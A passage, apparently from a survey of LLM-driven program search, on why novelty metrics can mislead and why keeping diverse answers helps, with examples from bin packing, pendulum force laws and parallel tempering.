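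A program can get a high novelty score without using a new design principle. For packing rules, the distance between two programs depends on the angle between the lists of scores they give to the bins. Suppose an item would leave gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in three bins. Best fit scores the bins −1, −2 and −3. Cubing these scores gives −1, −8 and −27, which leads to the same choice but is 0.07 away from the original. First fit, written as a rule that scores every bin −1, is also 0.07 away from best fit, although it can choose a different bin. If first fit scores every bin +1 instead, it packs items the same way as before, but its distance from best fit rises to 1.93.

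The diversity indices in the comparison of HSEvo with earlier systems had the same weakness.

### When several different answers are wanted

So far, success has meant finding the single highest-scoring program. Some searches need several good answers, and for those, diversity is part of the result.

Keeping diverse candidates is most clearly useful when the candidates are scientific hypotheses. Suppose a search for the force that pulls a pendulum back to the centre finds two formulas, one proportional to the angle *x* and the other to sin *x*. At 0.1 radians they differ by only 0.2%, so measurements with errors of 1% can't distinguish them, and a search that returns only the highest-scoring formula may choose the wrong one because of noise. If the search returns both, researchers can compare them and see that they should measure at a larger angle, such as 1 radian, where the formulas differ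 by 16%.

*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) treats variety among hypotheses as a goal of the search. As described earlier, it exchanges programs between a hot and a cold pool. This resembles parallel tempering, a classical method for sampling from a distribution with several separate peaks. In parallel tempering, a hot copy of the sampler moves easily between peaks and passes what it finds to a cold copy, which explores each peak in detail.

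If three hypotheses score 10, 10 and 7, an ordinary optimisation method such as greedy search can stop at whichever of the top two it finds first. A sampler that visits each hypothesis in proportion to exp(score/*T*), with *T* = 1, spends about 49% of its time on each of the top two and 2% on the third. This preserves variety among good answers without giving equal weight to bad ones. A real system can only approximate this, because a language model doesn't sample in exactly these proportions.

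Packing rules can also be more useful as a set. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that best fit wastes 5.8% on one type of problem and 3.9% on another, while a tight-fit rule wastes 7% and 2%. The averages are 4.85% and 4.5%. If we know which type of problem is coming, we can use best fit on the first type and the tight-fit rule on the second, which lowers the average to 3.9%. Adding a second version of best fit to the set would not lower it further.

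The same goes for Lehman and colleagues' search for walking robots to use as training examples. One can judge such a search by counting the distinct answers above a chosen quality threshold. A method might double that number without raising the best score, and the tests of CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and BaSE would then show no benefit.
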